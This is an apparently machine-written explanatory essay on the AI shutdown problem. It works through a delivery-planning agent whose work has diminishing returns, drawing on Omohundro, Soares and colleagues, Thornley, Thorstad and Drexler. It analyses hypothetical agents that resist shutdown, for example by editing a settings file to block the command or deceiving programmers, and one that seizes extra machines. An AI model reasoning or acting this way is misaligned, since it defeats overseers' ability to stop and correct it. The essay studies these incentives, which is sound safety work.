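# Why diminishing but positive marginal value still gives agents a reason to resist shutdown

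## What does an agent lose when it is stopped before the work is finished?

Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to let its overseers stop or correct it. People who study artificial agents care about it because a capable agent can work out in advance that it can do nothing more for its goal once someone switches it off. This gives the agent a reason to prevent shutdown, even if it doesn't fear death or feel hostile to anyone.

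The strength of an agent's reason to resist shutdown depends on the work. Half a bridge carries no traffic, so an agent that stops building halfway has achieved nothing. But many jobs produce something usable early, and further work improves it by smaller and smaller amounts. The tenth hour spent planning a delivery route, for example, may save the vans only a few hundred metres. An agent stopped during that hour seems to lose almost nothing. Whether it would mind being stopped depends on how it weighs small losses and on exactly what it loses.

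### Expected utility, shutdown and pause

An expected-utility maximizer is an agent that picks the option with the highest probability-weighted utility, where utility measures how much the agent wants an outcome. Suppose one option brings an outcome of utility 0.6 for certain, and another brings an outcome of utility 0.9 with probability 0.7 and utility 0 otherwise. The gamble's expected utility is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.63, so the maximizer gambles. It would also gamble if the expected utility were 0.601, because anything above 0.6 is enough.

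Utility measures how much an outcome matters to an agent, not the amount of money or the metres of road saved, so it already reflects any diminishing value. A second thousand pounds may matter less to the agent than the first, in which case it adds less utility. Discounting the utilities again when adding them up would be a mistake.

*Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms* (Zilberstein, 1994) lists two traditional reasons to interrupt a computation: to abort work whose result is no longer needed, and to suspend work briefly for something more urgent. It adds a third reason, that the consumer of the result considers it good enough. An agent doing the work might not share that judgement.

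Whether the work ever resumes matters most to an agent with a goal. After a pause, the agent carries on from where it was, but a shutdown is permanent. An agent resists shutdown when it acts to make its own interruption less likely, whatever it must give up to do so, for instance by disabling a switch or misleading the person who controls it.

### Work that can stop at any time

The technical history of jobs that have a usable result at every moment begins with Dean and Boddy (1988). *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* describes a hypothetical robot that has to classify objects on a conveyor belt before they reach the end. The objects appear at irregular intervals, so the robot has more time for some than for others. The longer it analyses an image, the more likely it is to classify the object correctly. A procedure that always needs ten seconds to produce a result is useless for an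 object that reaches the end of the belt in eight.

Dean and Boddy gave the name "anytime algorithms" to procedures that a controller can suspend and resume with negligible overhead, that return some answer whenever they are terminated, and whose answers improve in a well-behaved way with time. By extension, an anytime task has a usable result whenever it stops and a better one the longer it runs. The partial product is the result available at the moment of interruption.

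A year later, in *Solving Time-Dependent Planning Problems*, Boddy and Dean (1989) designed the planning for a robot courier that delivers parcels in Manhattan, a case close to the one used below. The goal was to maximize expected utility. The courier needs a tour, meaning an order in which to visit its addresses. The tour-planning procedure starts with any tour, even a random one, and looks for pairs of legs it can replace with a shorter pair. Each replacement produces another complete tour, so the courier still has a tour to follow if planning is interrupted. In a simulated street grid, the procedure came on average within 2% of the best tour length when it ran to completion.

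A performance profile is a curve that relates working time to the quality of the result. It usually shows expected quality, because nobody knows in advance how quickly the swaps will improve the route for a particular morning's addresses. Boddy and Dean therefore gathered statistics from randomly generated grids and used those to plan. The profiles that matter here have what Dean and Boddy call diminishing returns, which means that the curve rises but its slope never increases.

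Zilberstein divides algorithms that trade time for quality into interruptible algorithms, which always hold a usable result, and contract algorithms, which must be given their total running time in advance and may have nothing useful to show before it is up. For example, a route planner given exactly one hour might spend fifty minutes measuring distances and only then build a route. If it is stopped after forty minutes, it has produced only a table of distances. Contract algorithms are often easier to design than interruptible ones.

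Russell and Zilberstein (1991), in *Composing Real-Time Systems*, proposed a general way to make a contract algorithm interruptible. The system runs the algorithm repeatedly, giving each run twice as much time as the one before (1, 2, 4, 8 units and so on). When it is interrupted, it returns the result of the longest run it has completed.

*Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* (Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues, 2002) gives the clearest account of this loss. The worst moment to interrupt is just before a contract ends. Suppose the system is stopped just before time 15, when the contract of length 8 is about to finish. It has used 1 + 2 = 3 units on results that were later superseded, 4 units on the result it will return, and almost 8 units on a contract that returns nothing. After 15 units of running time, it therefore returns a result that would have taken 4 units if the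 stopping time had been known, a ratio of 3.75. Just before time 31, the ratio is 31/8, or about 3.9. The ratio approaches four but never exceeds it, so the last completed contract is always at least a quarter as long as the time elapsed.

Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing (1999) proved in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* that no sequence of contracts on one processor has a worst-case factor below 4. Bernstein and colleagues showed that with m processors in parallel, the best possible factor is (m + 1)^((m + 1)/m) / m, which is 4 for one processor and about 2.6 for two, and approaches 1 as m grows.

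This makes the class of anytime tasks much larger than it may first seem. An overseer who wants to be able to stop an agent without wasting its work can have an all-or-nothing procedure rebuilt so that a result is nearly always available, which at worst quadruples the running time.

### The delivery schedule

Suppose now that an agent plans the next day's round for a delivery firm. It improves the schedule for as long as it runs, and the value of the schedule after t hours of work is

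Q(t) = 1 − e^(−t).

Q is the schedule's value to the agent in utility, not its length in kilometres. It runs from 0, for a schedule no better than a random one, to 1, for the best attainable schedule. Zilberstein uses profiles of this family in a worked example, with a constant in the exponent that sets the speed of improvement; here the constant is 1. Each hour, the agent closes about 63% of the remaining gap in value between its schedule and the best one.

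Boddy and Dean's robot courier also has to account for the time it spends planning, because it makes no deliveries while it stands in the street improving its route. The firm's agent works overnight, while the vans are parked, so for now the time it takes doesn't delay any deliveries.

Two quantities are easy to confuse at this point. The marginal value is what the next unit of work adds to the product. The residual gain, R(t), is everything that continuing to the planned end T would still add:

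R(t) = Q(T) − Q(t) = e^(−t) − e^(−T).

When the planned end is far off, e^(−T) is close to zero and R(t) is simply e^(−t).

| Hours worked, t | Value in hand, Q(t) | Added by the next hour | Residual gain, R(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.233 | 0.368 |
| 3 | 0.950 | 0.031 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.004 | 0.007 |

An agent that is permanently shut down loses the whole residual gain, not just the next increment. After one hour, the next minute of work would add about 0.006 to the schedule's value. If the agent is shut down then, it loses 0.37, about sixty times as much, because the shutdown also cancels all the later minutes. The next minute's gain therefore understates what the agent has at stake, and the shorter the increment, the larger the difference.

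(With this particular profile there is a trap in the algebra. The slope of Q at time t is also e^(−t), so the marginal value per hour and the residual gain come out as the same number. That is an accident of the exponential curve with its constant set to 1. One of them is a rate and the other is a total.)

The doubling construction shows that an agent can still have something to lose during a flat stretch in the profile. Suppose the planner is a contract algorithm that yields Q(t) if it is given t in advance, and the firm runs it in contracts of one hour, two hours, four hours and so on. The one-hour contract finishes at t = 1 and the two-hour contract at t = 3. Between those times, the schedule in hand stays at 0.63. At t = 2, another half-hour of work adds nothing, so the marginal value is zero, but an agent that stops for good then forgoes 0.37.

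A short pause loses less value than a shutdown. Suppose the vans leave five hours after the agent starts (T = 5) and the overseer interrupts at t = 3. A shutdown leaves the firm with a schedule worth 0.950 instead of 0.993, a loss of 0.043. A one-hour pause leaves time for one more hour of work, which brings the schedule to 0.982, a loss of about 0.012. If the vans can also wait an hour, the pause causes no loss.

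All these figures, like the profile itself, are expectations. The agent may be about to find a much better route, or it may already have the best one without being able to tell. This uncertainty changes little for an expected-utility maximizer, because it bases its decision on the expected figure.

### The hope, and where it applies

An agent shut down after five hours therefore loses 0.007 on a scale where the best schedule is worth 1. Drexler (2019) also makes a respectable argument that an agent with a job like this should have no interest in its own survival. His argument, in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, builds on two theses of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that a wide range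 of final goals make the same subgoals useful, among them self-preservation and acquiring resources.

Drexler argues that self-preservation is useful for a wide range of goals, but not for all of them. It helps an agent whose goals concern the indefinite future. A system with a task of fixed scope and duration gains nothing, on balance, from securing its existence beyond the end of the task, and developers can train it not to waste effort on doing so. By the orthogonality thesis, a system of any intelligence can have such a task, so systems built for bounded, episodic tasks need not be agents with open-ended goals that call for self-preservation. For example, Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it has received. In a 2018 talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler described services in general as doing something people want "in bounded time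 with bounded resources", and he counted some of them, such as self-driving cars, as agents.

The delivery schedule looks like a model case because it has one round and one planned end. If the agent's utility depends only on that schedule, survival past T is worth nothing to it, so Drexler's conclusion seems right for shutdown after T. But an overseer who interrupts at t = 3 or t = 5 stops the agent while the residual gain from continuing is still above zero. Before T, the hope that the agent won't resist shutdown therefore depends on that gain being small.

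Drexler recalls that, in a conversation around 1990, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky pointed out that an agent with the narrow goal of playing the best possible game of chess could pursue it by converting all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. "The best attainable schedule" also requires the best possible result, so a task that ends by morning can still give an agent reasons to act far outside the task's scope before then. Drexler lists how to define a bounded task for a utility-directed agent as a subject for further study.

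He can also reply, more basically, that such systems need not be utility maximizers at all. He accepts von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that an agent whose choices meet certain conditions of rationality must choose as if it maximized the expected value of some utility function, and he grants that one can model a single service as such an agent. But the conditions are easy to meet. Even an agent that never does anything meets them, as does one that values all outcomes equally. A translation system maps one string of text to another, and it has no plans that could include its own continued running.

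That reply is right about some programs. One that swaps pairs of legs in a loop will not resist shutdown, however much residual gain an observer could compute for it. The objection to the hope applies only where the maximizer model does, that is, where the agent values the finished schedule, can foresee the interruption, and chooses among its actions, including any that affect the switch, by their expected utility. The remaining question is whether a loss of 0.007, five hours into the night, is too small for such an agent to act on.

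## Why would a maximizer resist for any gain, however small?

An expected-utility maximizer that loses nothing by resisting shutdown will resist for a gain of 0.007, or for any other positive gain.

### When resisting is free

Five hours into the night, long before the planned end, the overseer sends a command to shut the agent down permanently. The command passes through a settings file that the agent can edit. If the agent changes one line, it has a probability s of blocking the command and finishing the work. Suppose the edit has no downside for the agent. It takes no working time, uses up nothing the agent values and doesn't put the schedule at risk.

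If the agent complies, the firm keeps the partial product, which is worth Q(t). If the agent resists, the work finishes with probability s and yields Q(T). With probability 1 − s the command gets through anyway, and the firm has Q(t) as before. So

expected utility of complying = Q(t)

expected utility of resisting = s × Q(T) + (1 − s) × Q(t) = Q(t) + s × R(t).

The difference is s × R(t), which is positive whenever the agent has some chance of success and something left to gain. If s is 0.5, complying is worth 0.9933 and resisting 0.9966, so the agent edits the file. If the edit has only one chance in a hundred of working, the advantage shrinks to 0.00007, but the agent still edits the file because a maximizer chooses the better option however small its advantage.

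When people ignore a small gain, it is usually because getting it takes effort. Someone who leaves a penny on the pavement is weighing the penny against the trouble of bending down. The calculation above includes no such trouble, and a person who could have the penny without effort would have no reason to leave it there.

### Earlier versions of the argument

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced goal-seeking systems of any design will tend to protect themselves from harm. His standard example is a chess-playing robot. If someone turns the robot off, it plays no more games, so any action that allows this has very low utility by the robot's own values, and the robot will act to prevent it. He also used this example in a March 2008 talk, transcribed in Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*.

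A maximizer has a reason to resist shutdown even when it would lose very little. The delivery agent would lose less than a hundredth of its whole utility scale, and the comparison still favors resisting, just as it does for the chess robot, which would lose every game it would ever have played.

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues turned the idea into a small formal model. An agent acts, its programmers then press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. Its utility function assigns a fixed utility to shutting down after a press, and otherwise rewards its normal work. One of its possible first actions makes a press less likely, for example by deceiving the programmers, but does some harm to the normal work. Soares and colleagues prove that if the utility of shutting down is too low, the agent will choose this action despite the harm.

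They assume that the manipulation has a cost. With that cost set to zero, the advantage of manipulating in their formula reduces to

(fall in the chance of a press) × (value of working on − value of shutting down),

which for the delivery agent is s × R(t) again. The level below which shutting down pays "too little" also rises, until it equals the full value of working on. Any shortfall is then enough. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, a blog post that explains the paper, stresses that its results follow directly from expected-utility maximization and need no special feature of shutdown. The same reasoning would lead the delivery agent to take a free improvement of one metre to a van's route.

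### Small compared with what?

The figure of 0.007 looks small because we arbitrarily gave the best attainable schedule a value of 1. Soares and colleagues point out that two utility functions encode the same preferences over gambles if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. If we replace every utility U with aU + b, where a is greater than zero, b cancels because it is added to the expected utility of both options. The difference between resisting and complying becomes a × s × R(t), which has the same sign as before, so the agent makes the same choice.

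If a is 1,000 and s is 0.5, complying is worth about 993.3 and resisting about 996.6. The gap is now 3.4 instead of 0.0034, but the agent itself has not changed. It is no keener to survive, and its designers could not make it docile by dividing all its utilities by a million.

Ratios between differences in utility stay the same when the scale changes. The first five hours of work raised the schedule's value by 0.993 and all the remaining work would raise it by 0.007, so the agent can still gain about 1/147 of what it has already gained. The remaining gain is therefore small, but only relative to something else the agent cares about, such as the schedule it already has. The ratio would matter a great deal if resisting put that schedule at risk, but if the agent loses nothing by resisting, it has nothing to weigh against the gain.

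### Thornley's button

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves a result that doesn't use utilities and covers a wider class of agents than expected-utility maximizers. This suggests that sensitivity to tiny differences isn't peculiar to expected-utility maximization.

He considers an agent with a shutdown button and three possible actions. It can Leave the button alone, in which case it thinks someone will press it with probability g. It can try to Prevent a press, which lowers the probability to f, or try to Cause one, which raises it to h. If someone presses the button, the agent shuts down immediately; otherwise, it carries on. Its choice affects only the chance of a press, not what happens if the button is pressed or if it isn't.

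Thornley calls a probability distribution over the possible courses of events a "lottery". The agent expects one lottery if someone presses the button (the pressed lottery) and another if nobody does (the unpressed lottery). For the delivery agent after five hours, the pressed lottery is worth 0.9933 and the unpressed lottery is worth about 1. With invented probabilities, the agent's three actions compare as follows.

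| Action | Chance of a press | Expected value of the schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Leave | 0.5 | 0.9966 |
| Prevent | 0.4 | 0.9973 |
| Cause | 1 | 0.9933 |

Prevent lowers the chance of a press by g − f, which is 0.1. Multiplying this by the residual gain gives Prevent an advantage of 0.0007 over Leave. Here g − f replaces s from the first calculation, where g was 1 because the command was certain to arrive.

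Thornley's first theorem has two halves. If an agent meets six conditions and prefers the unpressed lottery to the pressed one, it will reliably choose Prevent. If it prefers the pressed lottery, it will reliably choose Cause. In plain words, the conditions are these:

- The agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on which other lotteries are available (Option Set Independence).
- If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z (Transitivity).
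- It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower one (Better Chances).
- Moving probability between prospects it is indifferent about makes no difference to it (Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries).
- It looks at least one step ahead, predicts what it would do or get after each possible result, and judges its present actions by those predictions (Backward Induction).
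- It doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what else happens (Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation).

In the proof, the agent is indifferent to the tampering itself, so its choice of action doesn't change how much it values either the unpressed or the pressed lottery. The three actions therefore differ only in how they divide the probability between the two. Prevent gives the most to the unpressed lottery, so by Better Chances an agent that prefers that lottery prefers Prevent. Thornley also assumes that an agent never takes an action if it strictly prefers another available one, so this agent chooses Prevent.

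Under the theorem, an agent that prefers the unpressed lottery chooses Prevent, however slight the preference. A maximizer whose utility depends only on the finished schedule meets all six conditions if it looks ahead, so the theorem and the calculation with s and R(t) agree for this agent.

An agent that ignores small gains violates Transitivity. Suppose the agent treats any two schedules as equally good if their values differ by less than 0.01. It is then indifferent between schedules worth 0.980 and 0.987, and between schedules worth 0.987 and 0.994, but it prefers 0.994 to 0.980. Thornley thinks it might be possible to train a useful agent that violates Transitivity, but he finds it hard to see how this would keep the agent from interfering with its button. This example only partly supports his doubt. The agent would leave the button alone after five hours, when it has only 0.007 to gain,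 but not after one hour, when it has 0.37 to gain.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) notes that some decision theorists reject Backward Induction, Transitivity or Option Set Independence as requirements of rationality. He accepts these conditions for the sake of argument. He instead questions the agent's indifference to tampering and how the theorem applies once a human has asked the agent to stop.

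The setting is also artificial because the agent can choose Prevent without using any time or resources, while a real attempt to block a button takes both. Thornley addresses this in a separate theorem about how much patient agents will give up to block it.

### The knife edge

Neither half of the theorem applies to an agent that has no preference between the pressed and unpressed lotteries. One might hope to build such an agent, or hope that work with diminishing returns produces one by itself once the gains are small enough.

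Thornley's second theorem shows why it is hard to keep an agent indifferent between a short run and a long run. The theorem retains Option Set Independence and Transitivity and adds Completeness, which means that for any two lotteries the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. If such an agent is indifferent between the two runs, making either one better or worse by any amount causes it to prefer whichever is now better. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley calls the exact balance that an overseer would need a "knife edge" and expects overseers to get it only rarely. To avoid this problem, he proposes giving up Completeness.

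He illustrates the theorem with an agent whose job is to discover facts. Its run can be short or long, and it finds between zero and five facts either way. Among runs of the same length, it prefers more facts to fewer. There are 6 × 6 = 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. Each short run can tie with at most one long run, because the agent ranks the long runs strictly among themselves. The agent can therefore be indifferent in at most 6 pairs, and it prefers one length to the other in at least 30. A useful agent has to distinguish between results, and the more finely it does so, the fewer of these pairs can be ties.

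In the delivery schedule example, suppose the firm tries to make the agent indifferent to shutdown by adding a fixed bonus to its utility whenever someone shuts it down. The bonus can balance the two options at only one moment of the night. After five hours the right bonus is 0.0067, which equals the residual gain from continuing. At four hours the residual gain is 0.0183, so the same bonus is too small and the agent still prefers to continue. At six hours the residual gain has fallen to 0.0025, so the agent would rather someone shut it down, and it would bring that about if it could do so without giving anything up. Even at five hours, the bonus works only if the firm has the performance profile exactly right and the agent learns nothing during the night that changes what it expects from more work.

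Without a bonus, diminishing returns bring the agent closer to indifference between resisting shutdown and accepting it. But a maximizer chooses whichever option it values more, however small the difference, so it still resists as long as resisting gains it anything.

Thornley's first two theorems together suggest that a discriminating agent will often try to prevent a press or to cause one, but they don't alone determine which. In his 2025 paper, Thornley describes the second theorem, along with earlier results by Soares and colleagues, as confirming a hypothesis from Omohundro and others that many goals give agents an incentive to resist shutdown. That seems a little too strong, because these results leave open how often the agent prefers to continue. For a task like the delivery schedule, the performance profile shows that more work improves the expected schedule, so an agent that cares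 only about the schedule prefers the unpressed lottery as long as R(t) is above zero.

### From a reason to a decision

So far the argument has moved quickly from "resisting would help" to "the agent resists", which is a different claim. A reason counts in favour of an action, but people act against some of their reasons every day. For example, the smell of fresh bread gives a passer-by a reason to go into the bakery, but most of the time they walk past.

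Mark Schroeder holds that an agent has some reason, however weak, to do anything that promotes one of its desires. On this view, the agent has a reason to make an edit that has one chance in a hundred of saving 0.007. But if reasons are this easy to have, they can't each settle what the agent should do. Omohundro calls self-protection a drive because it will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", which similarly describes a tendency that something else might overcome.

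When resisting shutdown has no downside, even a weak reason to resist is enough. The agent values only the schedule, and resisting improves the schedule's expected value without harming anything else. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the agent wants nothing besides the schedule.

The general argument for resistance starts from the instrumental convergence thesis, here the claim that self-preservation is useful for a wide range of goals. Proponents of the argument infer that agents with such goals are likely to pursue self-preservation, and therefore to avoid shutdown. Thorstad objects to the first inference. An agent may have many final goals, and some, such as respect for human preferences, may conflict with self-preservation. Survival may therefore serve one goal without serving the whole set. Whether it serves the whole set depends on what the other goals are, how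 much weight each has and how the agent balances goals that conflict. Thorstad also cites work by Gallow and Sharadin as pushback against the instrumental convergence argument.

The delivery firm can supply an example. Suppose the overseer wants the agent's computer for a program that draws up the drivers' rota. The agent cares about the rota too, but gives it only a tenth of the weight it gives the delivery schedule. The rota program improves its product at the same rate as the agent improves the schedule, and it has one hour. If the agent allows the shutdown, the rota adds 0.1 × 0.632 = 0.063 to its utility. If it blocks the shutdown, there will be no rota, and it gains R(t) on the schedule instead. The advantage of resisting is now

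s × (R(t) − 0.063).

After one hour R(t) is 0.37, so the agent resists for the sake of the schedule. After five hours R(t) is 0.007 and the agent complies. It switches from resisting to complying at about two and three-quarter hours, whatever the value of s, because a failed attempt to resist leaves both products as they would have been anyway. Resisting is still free in the sense used above and promotes one of the agent's goals right up to the end, but from the third hour on it would be the wrong choice by the agent's own standards.

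Thorstad is right, then, that the argument needs a premise about everything the agent wants. Soares and colleagues write that an agent with almost any utility function has incentives to prevent its own shutdown, because it can attain higher utility by continuing to operate. That explanation is sound when the utility function rewards only what the agent later achieves itself, but it doesn't show how common such functions are among the agents people might build.

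Despite Thorstad's objection, a maximizer still acts on small differences. An agent with many goals adds them up, and the total is hardly ever exactly zero. Once the rota is counted, the agent at five hours prefers shutdown by 0.056, and in Thornley's setting it would choose Cause. Thornley counts that as a failure because he wants agents that neither prevent nor cause a press of the shutdown button. Thorstad drops the ban on causing shutdown from his own version of the problem because he sees nothing wrong with an agent that encourages its own shutdown when continuing would lead to catastrophe.

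A second goal also makes the size of the residual gain matter. A rota worth 0.063 outweighs a gain of 0.007 but not one of 0.37, so diminishing returns do make an agent easier to stop if it has another goal that the shutdown serves. An agent that cares only about the delivery schedule has no such goal, so as long as resisting has no downside, it will comply only if the residual gain is exactly zero.

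## Does the gain from continuing ever reach zero?

On the delivery agent's curve, Q(t) = 1 − e^(−t), the value of the schedule never reaches 1, so continuing always adds some value before the planned end. But many jobs can be completed. Once a bath is full, more water adds nothing, so an agent whose job was to fill it would seem to lose nothing when someone switches it off.

### The broomstick

*Task (AI goal)*, an article in Arbital, an online AI alignment reference, shows what is wrong with this reply. The article uses an example from Disney's film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron and it keeps pouring until the workshop floods. Suppose the broomstick has a utility function that assigns an outcome 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1pm, and 0 otherwise. This seems to rule out flooding, because the goal concerns a single cauldron and has a deadline,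 and a few buckets should be enough to reach the highest possible utility. Arbital calls this a satisficing utility function, because every outcome is either satisfactory or unsatisfactory and nothing is better than satisfactory.

The broomstick still maximizes expected utility, though. When the only utilities are 1 and 0, expected utility is the probability of success. The cauldron looks full, but the broomstick's camera may be faulty or its memory may contain an error, so the probability is a little below 1. Another bucket raises it slightly. Nothing in the utility function counts against pouring, so the broomstick pours. The same reasoning applies to the next bucket.

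Soares (2017) used the same scene in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, a talk given at Google. His broom is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, but it has resources to spare, so it keeps fetching water in case there is a leak or "full" means slightly above the brim. He traces the problem to maximizing an expectation, which turns a goal that looks limited into an open-ended one.

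The premise that the broomstick can never be certain is known as Cromwell's rule. Under the rule, only logical truths and falsehoods get a probability of exactly 1 or 0. The statistician Dennis Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken.

This follows from Bayes' theorem, under which each piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis. Suppose the broomstick starts with even odds that the cauldron is full, and a camera that is right 99 times in 100 shows a full cauldron. The odds become 99 to 1, a probability of 0.99. If a second, independent camera agrees, they become 9,801 to 1, or about 0.9999. Each reading multiplies the odds by a finite number, so no finite series of readings brings the probability to 1. An agent that started with a probability of 1 would stay there whatever it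 saw.

Cromwell's rule leaves room for improvement, but a flood also requires an action that makes use of that room. The broomstick can't be certain that another bucket won't knock the cauldron over. If it thinks that is more likely than the bucket making the difference between success and failure, it will leave the cauldron alone. Arbital claims only that there can be an endless series of better and better policies. For a broomstick that can only pour, the series may be short. A more capable agent could also install better cameras or reinforce the cauldron, and it is harder to believe that every such precaution would do more harm than good.

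### What another nine is worth

Arbital's *Mild optimization* describes an agent that has to paint a car pink. Its utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. The agent prefers a plan with a 0.9999 probability of success to one with 0.999, even though more pink cars would add no utility.

The better plan is worth 0.0009 more. If the agent's utility function ignores effort, the agent will take the better plan even if it uses far more paint and electricity. If the utility function subtracts effort, the agent will take the better plan only if the extra effort reduces utility by less than 0.0009.

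The same subtraction can stop the broomstick. Suppose it can repeatedly cut the remaining chance of failure to a tenth, but loses 0.0001 in utility each time. Raising the chance of success from 0.999 to 0.9999 gains 0.0009, so it continues. Raising it again to 0.99999 gains only 0.00009, less than the loss, so it stops. It is still maximizing expected utility, unlike an agent that accepts any plan above some threshold.

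Arbital's broomstick can't pour usefully after 1pm, but it loses nothing by working until then, so the deadline gives it no reason to finish early. Soares's claim that the broom will always look for ways to raise the probability that the cauldron is full depends on the same assumption, that the broom has no other use it cares about for its spare resources.

### When time has a cost

The strongest counterexample to an endless reason to continue is therefore an agent whose objective penalizes the time it spends working. This idea is older than the broomstick argument. In 1958, Herbert Simon described decision-making as finding the best decision after subtracting the cost of computing it.

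Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later developed rational metareasoning, a theory of how an agent should choose what to think about and when to stop thinking. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes the value of a computation in this theory as the improvement in the decision that the agent can expect from performing it and then continuing optimally, minus a penalty for all the computing involved. If no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop and act.

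In *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, Hansen and Zilberstein (2001) applied this to procedures that can stop at any time. In the simplest version, the utility of a result is its intrinsic value minus a penalty for the time it took. The optimal rule is to stop as soon as the expected value of further computation is no longer positive. Calculating this exactly requires considering every later decision about whether to continue, so many systems look only one step ahead. They proved that this shortcut is optimal if the calculation itself takes negligible time, the expected gain from the next step never rises as quality improves, and the time penalty for the next step never falls as time passes. Under these conditions, if the next step isn't worth taking, no later step will be.

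Suppose the delivery firm rents the agent's computer by the hour, and each hour of work reduces the agent's utility by 0.05. The rent stops when the agent hands over the schedule or someone shuts it down. The agent's utility if it stops after t hours is now

1 − e^(−t) − 0.05t.

The agent gains from continuing as long as the marginal value of its work, e^(−t) per hour, exceeds the time penalty of 0.05 per hour. The two are equal at t = ln 20, or about 3.0, so the agent stops on its own after about three hours. The table compares the raw residual gain, assuming the planned end is far off, with the gain that remains after subtracting the time penalty.

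| Hours worked, t | Raw residual gain | Net gain from continuing to the stopping point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.218 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.036 |
| 2.5 | 0.082 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0 |

At two hours, the agent has almost one more hour of worthwhile work left. That work would add 0.0853 to the schedule's value and cost 0.0498 in rent, for a net gain of about 0.036.

From three hours on, the net gain is zero. It doesn't become negative, because an agent that can stop by itself loses nothing by being free to continue. Once more planning isn't worth the rent, the agent has no reason to prevent or cause an interruption of the planning. In this respect a cost of time works better than the bonus for being shut down, which balanced the two options at only one moment and afterwards made the agent want a shutdown.

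The firm doesn't need to choose the rent precisely to get this result. If the rent is k an hour, with k between 0 and 1, the agent stops after ln(1/k) hours. Halving the rent adds about 42 minutes, and even at 0.001 an hour the agent stops within seven hours. If the rent is 1 or more, it never starts. But the rent has to count in the agent's own utility function. If the firm pays rent that the agent doesn't care about, the agent will keep improving the schedule until the vans leave.

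Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, proved a more general result for an agent that gathers evidence before choosing between actions. If every computation lowers the agent's utility by the same positive amount c, an optimal agent stops computing with probability one, and its expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by c. The value of perfect information is how much better the agent could expect to do if it already knew exactly how good each action would turn out to be.

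A broomstick that is 99.9% sure of success can gain at most 0.001 in utility from perfect information. If each check reduces its utility by 0.0001, it should expect to make at most ten checks. This limit applies only to the average number of checks. Hay and colleagues give an example in which evidence for and against an action can keep cancelling out, so an optimal agent has a small chance of computing for any given length of time. The limit rises as the reduction per check shrinks, and there is no limit if checks don't reduce utility, as with Arbital's broomstick.

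So a maximizer can run out of reasons to work even though it is never certain that it has succeeded.

### Before the stopping point

If the overseer sends the shutdown command after two hours, the agent still stands to lose 0.036. That is about a quarter of the raw residual gain, but the agent will block the command if there is no penalty for doing so. The rent is charged for working, so a penalty for resisting would be counted separately.

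An overseer can also easily misjudge whether the stopping point has passed. If the planner runs in contracts of doubling length, its schedule doesn't improve between t = 1 and t = 3, so at t = 2 a rule based on the next half hour would stop the work to save 0.025 in rent. But waiting until t = 3 for the two-hour contract to finish raises the schedule's value from 0.632 to 0.865 for 0.05 in rent, a net gain of 0.183. An agent that looks further ahead than its overseer therefore has a substantial reason to resist shutdown at t = 2, even though it seems to have none.

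In *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction*, Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein (2018) measured how much utility is lost through such shortsighted stopping. They ran a standard tour-improving procedure on 50-city problems, with a utility function that rewarded quality and penalized time. Two methods that looked one step ahead lost on average 14% and 34% of the attainable utility, while two that looked for the best future stopping point lost less than 2%. According to the paper, real algorithms often go through stretches of little or no improvement, during which a one-step rule tends to stop too early. Hay and colleagues proved that in their setting the one-step rule can stop too early but never too late, because the optimal policy continues whenever the one-step rule does.

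A time penalty can also give the agent a new reason to acquire resources. Soares quotes Russell's warning that an optimizer will often push any variable its objective leaves out to an extreme value. The delivery agent's utility function penalizes hours but not processor use. If the agent could take over enough machines to work a thousand times as fast, it would stop after about 36 seconds with a net utility of 0.999, compared with at most 0.800 on one machine. That gain of about 0.2 is far more than the 0.036 it would lose by being shut down at two hours. To remove the incentive to take over machines, the firm would have to penalize processor use too, along with anything else the agent could use instead.

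### Checking and guarding the schedule

After three hours, further planning is worth less than the rent. The agent may still have other work to do on the same schedule.

An agent that has finished its task might still gain something by checking the result. *A Little Puzzle about Termination*, a blog post, starts from Bostrom's example of an agent whose final goal is to make 32 paperclips. Such an agent could count its paperclips repeatedly. But if it cares only about how many paperclips exist, and not about how sure it is, a recount has value only because the agent might find 31 and make another one.

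The delivery agent can estimate the value of a check. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the schedule sends a van down a closed road, which would reduce the schedule's value by 0.1, and that a check would certainly find and correct the mistake. The check is worth 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002. At 0.05 an hour, it is worth doing if it takes less than about two and a half minutes. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), a paper on AI agents that operate graphical interfaces, likewise considers whether verifying an outcome or reasoning further would bring enough benefit to be worthwhile. Once the vans have left and nobody can change the route, the check is worth nothing, so a deadline does limit this kind of work.

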